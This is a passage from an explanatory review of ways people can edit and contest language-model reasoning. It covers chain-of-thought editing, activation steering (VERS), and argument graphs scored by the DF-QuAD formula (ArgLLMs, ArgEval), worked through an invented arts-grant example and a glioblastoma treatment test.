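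The paper also reports that editing the chain uses about 40 per cent fewer tokens than sending a follow-up message, which has to include the whole conversation. This makes the model cheaper to run but may not save the reviewer time. She still has to read the chain, and rewriting a passage may take her longer than typing "step 4 is wrong".

Most of the corrections came from a program that could see the reference solution. On 200 of the hardest problems, its corrections led to the right answer within four rounds in 150 cases, and students' corrections did so in 172. The results therefore show how well a model uses a good correction, but not whether a reviewer without the answer would find the error.

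Much of the benefit also comes from the software's rewriting. Leaving out the text processing lowered the correction score on Gaokao-MM by 23.3 per cent, and leaving out the model that condenses the prompt lowered it by 17.6 per cent. These losses are close to the method's average lead over follow-up messages, so putting an edited passage straight back into the chain might work no better than describing the mistake.

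Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may also follow a wrong correction and invent a justification for it. If the arts fund's reviewer misreads the budget, a model that follows corrections more readily will write a well-argued refusal based on her mistake.

### Keeping the change in one place

*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a version that needs only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to number its steps, ask whether the user wants to change any, rewrite only the steps that logically depend on the change, and wait for approval before answering. A reviewer could try this in an ordinary chatbot.

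The model still has to decide which steps depend on the one the user edited. In Yoo's example about treating minority dialects fairly, the user revises step 4 of nine, and the model rewrites steps 5 to 9, including one on documentation. All five may have depended on step 4, but the user has to reread them to find out. Yoo reports no experiment, so it is unknown how often models follow the instruction.

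An older design, from *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022), sets firmer boundaries by splitting a task into separate model calls and letting people edit the results passed between them. For the theatre, one call could list the facts, a second could assign strengths, and a third could read only the finished table and give a verdict. If the reviewer corrected the table before the third call, the old argument about staff pay would no longer be in the model's input, though the model could still weigh the table in an unexpected way. In a study with 20 people, participants produced better results with the chain than with a single call about 82 per cent of the time.

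### VERS: editing a description of the internal state

All these methods change text that the model reads. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) instead changes the model's activations, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes next. It uses two other models, one that puts the activations at a given point into words and one that turns a description back into activations.

The description ends with a prediction of what the model will write next. For the "doubt" edit, VERS replaces this prediction with one that expects a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that." It then converts both the original and the edited description into activations and subtracts one from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *d*, which VERS adds to the model's state:

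*new state* = *state* + 0.25 × (length of *state*) × *d*

Vitenko tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, while it solved mathematics problems. The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt after a single edit. Half the test points came before an ordinary paragraph, and the other half before one that originally began with "Wait".

| Test point | No change | Random change of the same size | "Doubt" edit | "Continue" edit |
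|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 74.2% |

The random change didn't increase doubt, so the meaning of the edit seems to matter. But even with the doubt edit, almost two thirds of the ordinary paragraphs opened without doubt. Vitenko also averaged doubt edits from 35 points in one solution and added the result at every paragraph break, but this produced no clear increase in doubt.

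The averaged "continue" edit worked better. It shortened the model's output on grade-school problems by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across four model sizes.

A method like this could one day give reviewers a "check this again" button. But they couldn't use it to tell the model that staff pay is 33 per cent of the budget, and more checking may not help. Adding the reverse of the "continue" direction almost doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, with no clear change in accuracy. In a separate set of 1,000 solutions, only 1.8 per cent of the model's own episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one.

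The descriptions are also too unreliable to review as explanations. One included a quotation that didn't appear in the solution. Activations rebuilt from them accounted for 63 per cent of the variation on web and chat text but only 30 per cent on reasoning. VERS also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely provide.

### The work left for the reviewer

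| Method | Finding the passage | Phrasing the change | Checking what else moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | Hippo asks about missing information; she looks for errors in the tree | Short answers, or new text for a box | She checks the other boxes for contradictions and reads the new advice |
| Deep Interaction | She reads the whole chain | She rewrites the faulty passage, and software turns it into a prompt | She reads a new chain and a new answer |
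| Co-CoT | She reads the numbered steps | She asks for the change in a message | She rereads the later steps and makes sure the earlier ones haven't changed |
| VERS | Software can apply the edit at paragraph breaks | She picks "doubt" or "continue" | She reads the whole answer, which contains no record of the edit |

Finding the faulty passage may well be the hardest part. In the arithmetic experiment, students who read plain text missed about a third of the faulty steps, even though they had good reason to expect errors. None of the editing studies measured how well reviewers find mistakes when they don't know the answer, so a method could do well in those studies and still be of little use to someone who can't spot the mistake.

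A table makes it easier to check what else changed after an edit. The model may express the same reasoning in entirely new words, and software that highlights every difference would then mark almost the whole text. If the model also fills in the theatre's table before and after the edit, the reviewer can compare four rows and see that the late report has gone from two minus signs to three. The table might not faithfully represent the model's reasoning, but she could use it to decide which parts of the text to check.

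She also has to allow for chance. If the model recommends refusing the unedited application in only 60 per cent of runs, a single recommendation to pay after her edit is weak evidence that the edit worked.

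## Argument graphs whose edits recompute the decision: ArgLLMs and ArgEval

When a reviewer edits a chain of thought, the model has to decide again, and the new verdict may depend more on chance than on her edit. With ArgLLMs (argumentative large language models), the model writes and scores arguments for and against a claim, but a formula computes the verdict from the scores. If the reviewer changes a score, the formula immediately recomputes the verdict, and the same scores always produce the same verdict. Freedman and colleagues presented the method in 2025 at the AI conference AAAI.

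### Building the graph

ArgLLMs classify claims as true or false. The paper's opening example is "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." The method prompts a model for a short argument supporting the claim and, separately, for one against it. The model may answer "N/A" if it can't produce a convincing argument. It is then prompted to rate how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100 per cent. This rating is the argument's base score, its strength before the formula takes any other arguments into account.

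The result is a small argument graph with the claim at the top and a supporter and an attacker below it. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these two, which makes seven boxes including the claim.

In the Kepler example, the supporting argument is that his works were once controversial, and it has a score of 0.85. The attacking argument has a score of 0.70, but it begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than a reason to think the claim false. A reviewer could reasonably lower the attacking argument's score.

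Under the prompt, a single score covers both whether the argument is true and how well it bears on the claim. A reviewer who thinks an argument is true but irrelevant therefore has to lower the same score as one who thinks it is false.

### The DF-QuAD formula

The formula, DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), dates from 2016. It first combines the strengths on each side:

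*support* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

*attack* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the strengths of the supporters, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are those of the attackers. A side without arguments counts as 0. The formula then moves the claim's base score, *b*, towards 1 if the support is greater and towards 0 if the attack is greater:

*strength* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*support* − *attack*), if *support* ≥ *attack*

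*strength* = *b* − *b* × (*attack* − *support*), if *attack* > *support*

In a deeper graph, the program starts at the bottom and works up to the claim. The verdict is "true" if the claim's final score is above 0.5.

In the paper's example of an edit, the attacker has a base score of 0.9 and the verdict is "false", which is wrong. A user notices a fallacy in the attacker and cuts its score to 0.5, and the verdict changes to "true". The calculation below uses those two scores, with invented scores of 0.5 for the claim and 0.7 for the supporter:

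| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attack | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Calculation | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 |
| Strength of the claim | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Verdict | False | True |

With one argument on each side and the claim starting at 0.5, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher score, so a reviewer can predict it without the formula. For the same reason, when Freedman and colleagues tested a second formula, called quadratic energy, its accuracy in this simplest setting was identical to the first formula's for every model and dataset.

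### Small changes and close calls

An edit to one argument changes the result much less when other arguments are on the same side. Suppose a claim at 0.5 has two supporters at 0.9 each and an attacker at 0.3. The combined support is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the claim ends at 0.845. If the reviewer cuts one supporter from 0.9 to 0.5, the combined support is still 0.95 and the claim ends at 0.825. The cut changes the result by 0.02, compared with 0.20 for a cut of the same size in the previous example.

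This is sensible if the two supporters are independent reasons, since refuting one doesn't weaken the other. But a model may write two supporters that rest on the same fact, such as "the theatre taught 120 young people" and "local demand for youth theatre is high", and the formula will still count them as two reasons. A reviewer who finds that the theatre taught only 12 people has to notice that both boxes need changing.

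When a claim has many supporters and attackers, a tiny change in its score can also reverse the verdict. With four supporters and four attackers at 0.7 each, both sides come to 0.992 and the claim stays at 0.5, which counts as false. Lowering one attacker to 0.3 raises the claim to 0.505 and changes the verdict to true. A reviewer who saw only the verdict would think she had settled the matter, even though the two sides are still nearly tied.

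*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a similar graph to record decisions about data, describes the strengths of claims as scores for comparison, "not calibrated probabilities". A strength of 0.8 doesn't mean that a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true. The paper also notes that the framework doesn't supply the base scores, so someone or something has to assign them first.

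### What contestability guarantees

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD, both of which use a distinction between "pro" and "con" arguments. An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. An objection to an objection is therefore pro, because its path contains two attacks.

The first property, base score contestability, says that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the strength of the claim, and raising that of a con argument never increases it. Let τ(β) be the base score of an argument β and σ(α\*) the final strength of the claim, with a prime for the values after the edit. If τ(β) < τ′(β) and no other base score changes, then:

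- σ(α\*) ≤ σ′(α\*) if β is pro;
- σ(α\*) ≥ σ′(α\*) if β is con.

The second property, argument relation contestability, extends this to adding a new argument β. The proof treats β as already present with a base score of 0, so adding it amounts to raising that score. Deleting it has the opposite effect.

The properties determine the direction of any change but not its size, and the "≤" also allows for no change at all. If one supporter has a strength of exactly 1, the combined support is 1 regardless of the other supporters' strengths, so editing them has no effect. Quadratic energy adds the strengths instead, which guarantees some change except at the extremes of 0 and 1. With the two strong supporters above, the same cut would lower the claim's strength from 0.846 to 0.774, a much more visible change.

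Like the arts fund's adding-up rule, they don't guarantee that the new verdict is better. The formula would have given the same result if the user in the paper's example had misread a sound argument.

The guarantees also require a tree, in which each argument reaches the claim by only one path. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) note that the direction of an edit's effect can become unpredictable when an argument reaches the claim by several paths. For example, the council's promise of £15,000 supports the theatre's application by showing local backing, but it also supports the objection that the theatre needs less from the fund. Raising the promise's score could therefore move the result in either direction. An ArgLLM avoids this by building only trees, so the promise would have to appear in two boxes and the reviewer would need to edit both.

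### Starting from the desired result

In Yin and colleagues' method, the reviewer instead names the strength she wants, and a program searches for changes to the link weights that produce it. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an argument's strength before it reaches the next box. Lowering a weight means that the argument matters less here without implying that it is false, a distinction that a single base score can't represent.

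The program changes each weight slightly, measures how much the result moves, and adjusts the weights accordingly until the result is close enough to the target. In one experiment, it succeeded on every randomly generated graph of 10 to 100 arguments, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The researchers set each target halfway between the highest and lowest strengths that the weights allowed, so it was always possible to reach.

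Those limits can be very wide. In the earlier example, with a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.9, the claim's strength can be anywhere from 0.05, if the supporter is ignored, to 0.85, if the attacker is ignored. A reviewer who had already decided to pay the theatre could get weights that justified paying, and a colleague could get weights that justified refusing. The program can show which links matter most, but someone still has to give a reason for each new weight.

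In other cases, changing the weights can move the rating only slightly. In the paper's illustration, a system rates a film at 0.827 and the user would prefer 0.3. Under the formula used there, changing the weights can't lower the rating below about 0.77, because nearly all of it comes from the film's own base score. The user would have to change the base score or add new arguments.

### The price in accuracy

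Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of claims. The test with the strongest model, GPT-4o, used 500 claims based on medical exam questions, half of them true:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 85% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 82% |
| Graph, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74–76% |
| Graph, with the claim starting at the model's confidence | 80–83% |

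The two figures in each range are for the shallow and deep graphs. A verdict based on the arguments alone is 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate than a direct answer. With 500 claims, the margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. In 100 claims, about 25 of the graph's verdicts would be wrong, compared with 15 of the direct answers. A reviewer would have to correct ten of the graph's wrong verdicts, without changing any correct ones, to match the accuracy of the direct answers.

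The researchers suggest that even strong models have a limited ability to write and score arguments without training for the task. One likely difficulty is that a model can often write a persuasive argument for a false claim, and must then recognize the flaws in that argument when scoring it.

Most of the loss disappears if the claim starts at the model's own confidence instead of at 0.5, but that confidence brings back an unexplained element. Suppose the model is 95 per cent confident in the claim and the arguments are the same as before, a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.9. The claim ends at 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the verdict is "true" although the stronger argument is against it. The verdict would reverse only if the attack exceeded the support by more than 0.47.

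The Kepler example shows the same effect. Its two arguments would raise a claim's strength from 0.5 to only 0.575, but the paper gives a final strength of 0.75, which implies a starting confidence of about 0.71.

The reviewer can also edit the starting confidence, and the formula will recompute the verdict. But the graph contains no reason for that number that she could dispute, so she can only replace the model's estimate with her own, which is close to overruling the verdict directly.

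The arguments, which are the parts of the graph a reviewer can dispute, also added little to accuracy. Decisions based on GPT-4o's confidence alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and adding the graph changed this to 83 or 80 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, the graph changed accuracy by at most two points on any of the three sets.

### A newer model, and a better graph

Those models date from 2024, but the loss persists with a recent one. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer 2,186 yes-or-no questions predicting the outcomes of debates, including whether a petitioner won a Supreme Court case and whether a reply in an online discussion changed someone's mind.

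| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 64.6–65.7% |
| DeepSeek's direct answer | 74.4% |
| Decider's direct answer | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' graph, starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Han and colleagues' graph, starting at Decider's confidence | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek reads this last graph and gives its own verdict | 75.1% |

Decider, a model from the AI company Perplexity, returns a probability for each possible answer. Han and colleagues build their graph by having DeepSeek generate arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the transcript. They score an argument's validity separately from its relevance to the box above it.

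Their graph with a neutral start did as well as DeepSeek's direct answer, which suggests that the loss in accuracy isn't inevitable. But a debate transcript already contains people's arguments, so the result may not carry over to a claim presented without any, such as one about Kepler.

The last row is relevant to tables like STRUX's, which have strengths but no rule for combining them. In this experiment, DeepSeek received the same arguments, scores and links as the formula, along with Decider's confidence, but its verdicts were 3.3 points less accurate. The formula, as a fixed rule, was also more predictable.

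Starting from Decider's confidence again raised accuracy, by 3.7 points. Most of the result again came from that confidence, since Decider alone was only 1.4 points behind the full graph. The arguments were most useful when Decider was unsure. Where it was at least 80 per cent confident, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

The verdict is computed from the scored arguments, so the explanation of that step is faithful by construction. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules both make the decision and explain it.

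The graph doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or gave them those scores, so the theatre's postcode can still affect both without appearing in the graph. The model might score the objection about the late report at 0.9 for this theatre and at 0.5 for a theatre in another postcode whose report was equally late.

A tester who changes the postcode and reruns the model learns more from a graph than from the verdict alone, because each argument has its own score. If only the score for the objection about the late report changes, dropping from 0.9 to 0.5, she knows the postcode affected that objection.

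The scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. In a pilot test with Mixtral, an open model, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and scoring arguments. On the same 200 claims, the accuracy of shallow graphs starting at 0.5 ranged from 56 to 77 per cent. The formula always gives the same verdict for the same graph, but a reviewer who runs the model again may get a different graph.

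### ArgEval: one graph for many cases

An edit to an ArgLLM's graph affects only the claim under review. The model writes a new graph for the next claim and may repeat the mistake. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) describe ArgEval, which keeps and reuses its graphs. They tested it on recommending treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

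1. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. The researchers kept nine of the 179 entries, all of them single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mention.
2. For each treatment, the model writes general arguments for and against, scores them, and attaches a condition to each. One objection to surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain with an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of how well people manage daily life.
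3. For each new patient, a model extracts the details that the conditions mention from a written description.
4. Software removes every argument whose condition isn't met, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment from the rest.

The arts fund could use the same method. Here is an invented general graph for the claim "the fund should pay in full", which starts at 0.5:

| Argument | Applies when | Base score |
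|---|---|---|
| Supports: the applicant teaches many young people | It taught more than 100 last year | 0.7 |
| Opposes: staff pay is too high | Staff pay is over 40% of the budget | 0.8 |
| Opposes: the last report was late | The report came over a month late | 0.5 |

If the model extracts the false 45 per cent from the theatre's application, all three arguments apply. The combined attack is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the claim's final strength is 0.40. With the correct 33 per cent, the objection about staff pay no longer applies, so the attack falls to 0.5 and the claim's final strength is 0.60.

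The reviewer can correct the figure for this theatre alone, or correct the definition the model follows when extracting the figure from every later application.

ArgEval also leaves less of the decision unexplained. The model writes and scores the arguments before it sees any applicant, so the theatre's postcode can't raise the score of the objection about the late report. The postcode could still influence how the model extracts details from the application, but the reviewer can check those details against the file. A bias in the general arguments would affect every applicant, but anyone could inspect the arguments for it.

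### How well ArgEval recommends treatments

The test used 360 invented patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped write and check rules that labelled each of the nine treatments as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, giving 3,240 labels.

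The best version of ArgEval, which used Qwen3-30B, matched 88.2 per cent of the labels. The same model matched 86.3 per cent when it scored each treatment directly. But the sixteen versions of ArgEval matched between 44.3 and 88.2 per cent, depending on the model, the depth of the graph and other settings. Dejl and colleagues explain that a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to tell a good version from a bad one.

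Letting the model choose each treatment's starting score made ArgEval worse in all eight comparisons, whereas using the model's confidence made ArgLLMs more accurate. In ArgLLMs, that confidence is about the specific claim being judged. ArgEval sets the starting score before it has any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient.

The 88.2 per cent comes from a lenient measure. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". A score of 0.4 therefore counts as correct for two of the three labels. If the ranges include their endpoints, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three. In the versions with a neutral start, any treatment to which no argument applies gets that score. The researchers chose overlapping ranges because medical decisions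 are often uncertain.

The labels also came from fixed rules about a few details, which is close to how ArgEval works. Real oncologists' decisions might fit ArgEval's conditions less well.

ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it generates fewer tokens. The model writes the arguments once and then only extracts each patient's details, so the best version generated about 1.4 million tokens for all 360 patients, a quarter as many as the same model generated when scoring the treatments directly.

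### Two corrections prompted by one patient

Dejl and colleagues then took a mediocre version of ArgEval, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and corrected its recommendations for one patient. This version had rightly recommended a radiation dose of 40 gray, but it had also ranked two unsuitable treatments, a dose of 60 gray and surgery, above a suitable drug.

The graph for the larger dose had four arguments for it and two against. The arguments against it rested on the correct point that older patients usually do better with 40 gray, but the arguments for it, which focused on the larger dose suiting patients who function well, outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the opposing arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.

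Surgery needed a different kind of correction. The graph already contained the right objections, but the model didn't apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers left the arguments alone and clarified the descriptions of two details that the model has to extract.

Together, these corrections raised the share of matching labels from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent, a net gain of about 250 labels. They also improved the ranking of treatments. The corrected system matches only three more labels than gpt-oss-20b does without ArgEval, so the corrections closed a gap but did not produce a clear lead.

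The gain is large partly because the invented patients resemble one another. A third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a single clarification can correct up to 120 labels for surgery. Half are 75 or 85 years old. In a real clinic, the benefit of a correction would depend on how many later patients share the feature that prompted it. The lenient measure also adds to the gain, because a treatment only has to move from just above 0.5 to just below it to match "not recommended".

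### How a bad edit spreads

A mistaken correction applies to as many cases as a good one. Suppose the arts fund had agreed in advance to let the theatre submit its report late. The reviewer sees that the objection about lateness is unfair and cuts its base score from 0.5 to 0.1. The score of the theatre's claim rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which seems right.

A month later, a dance school applies. It submitted its last report late without permission, and the only argument in its favour has a score of 0.4. Under the old graph, its claim would have ended at 0.45 and the fund would not have paid in full, but the claim now ends at 0.65. The reviewer did not consider the dance school when she made the edit, and whoever handles its application may have no reason to question a score of 0.1.

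She could instead have added an argument attacking the objection, "the fund agreed to a later date", with a base score of 0.9 and the condition that the file contains such an agreement. For the theatre, this reduces the objection's strength from 0.5 to 0.05, and the claim ends at 0.825. For the dance school, whose file has no such agreement, the new argument doesn't apply and the claim stays at 0.45. This takes more thought than changing a score, because she has to work out what makes the theatre's case different.

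The fund could also test an edit before saving it. Once the model has extracted the details of past applications, recomputing their results takes only arithmetic, so the software could list every old decision that the edit would change. Changing one base score in a tree can move the claim's score in only one direction, so the list for the reviewer's first edit would contain only applicants who gain. A colleague could check whether those applicants deserve the better result. If the edit changes the definition of a detail, the model has to read the old applications again, which is slower and less certain.

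Dejl and colleagues call a system globally contestable if a correction on one case can improve its results on others. Bad corrections can spread too, so a hospital would need rules about who may change the shared graph.

### ArgLLM-App

Anyone with access to OpenAI's models can edit such a graph in a public web application. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes the application, using the claim "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" as an example. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider or use buttons to add arguments that support or attack it, and the program recomputes the verdict after each change. They can also upload PDF documents for the model to draw on when it writes arguments.

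Users can also type an objection into a chat window, and the software turns it into an argument and attaches it to the graph. This is convenient, but it relies on a language model to interpret and place the objection. If the model misstates the objection or attaches it to the wrong box, the formula will compute the effect of an argument that the user didn't make, so users should check the resulting change to the graph.

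The application limits graphs to two levels below the claim to avoid overloading users, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers per argument, so the largest graph has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 boxes. A graph that large is tiring to read, and moving most of its sliders has little effect, because several arguments on the same side soon bring the combined strength close to 1.

None of the papers on ArgLLMs, ArgEval or ArgLLM-App reports a test with users, and the first two leave such tests to future work. The nearest evidence is the Graphionale experiment, where argument maps helped people find errors in verbal puzzles but not in visual ones. Participants in that experiment couldn't edit the maps. We don't yet know how often people would lower the score of a bad argument, or how often they would lower the score of a good argument they disliked. The published examples of successful edits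 don't show this, because the researchers already had the correct labels when they chose which scores to change.
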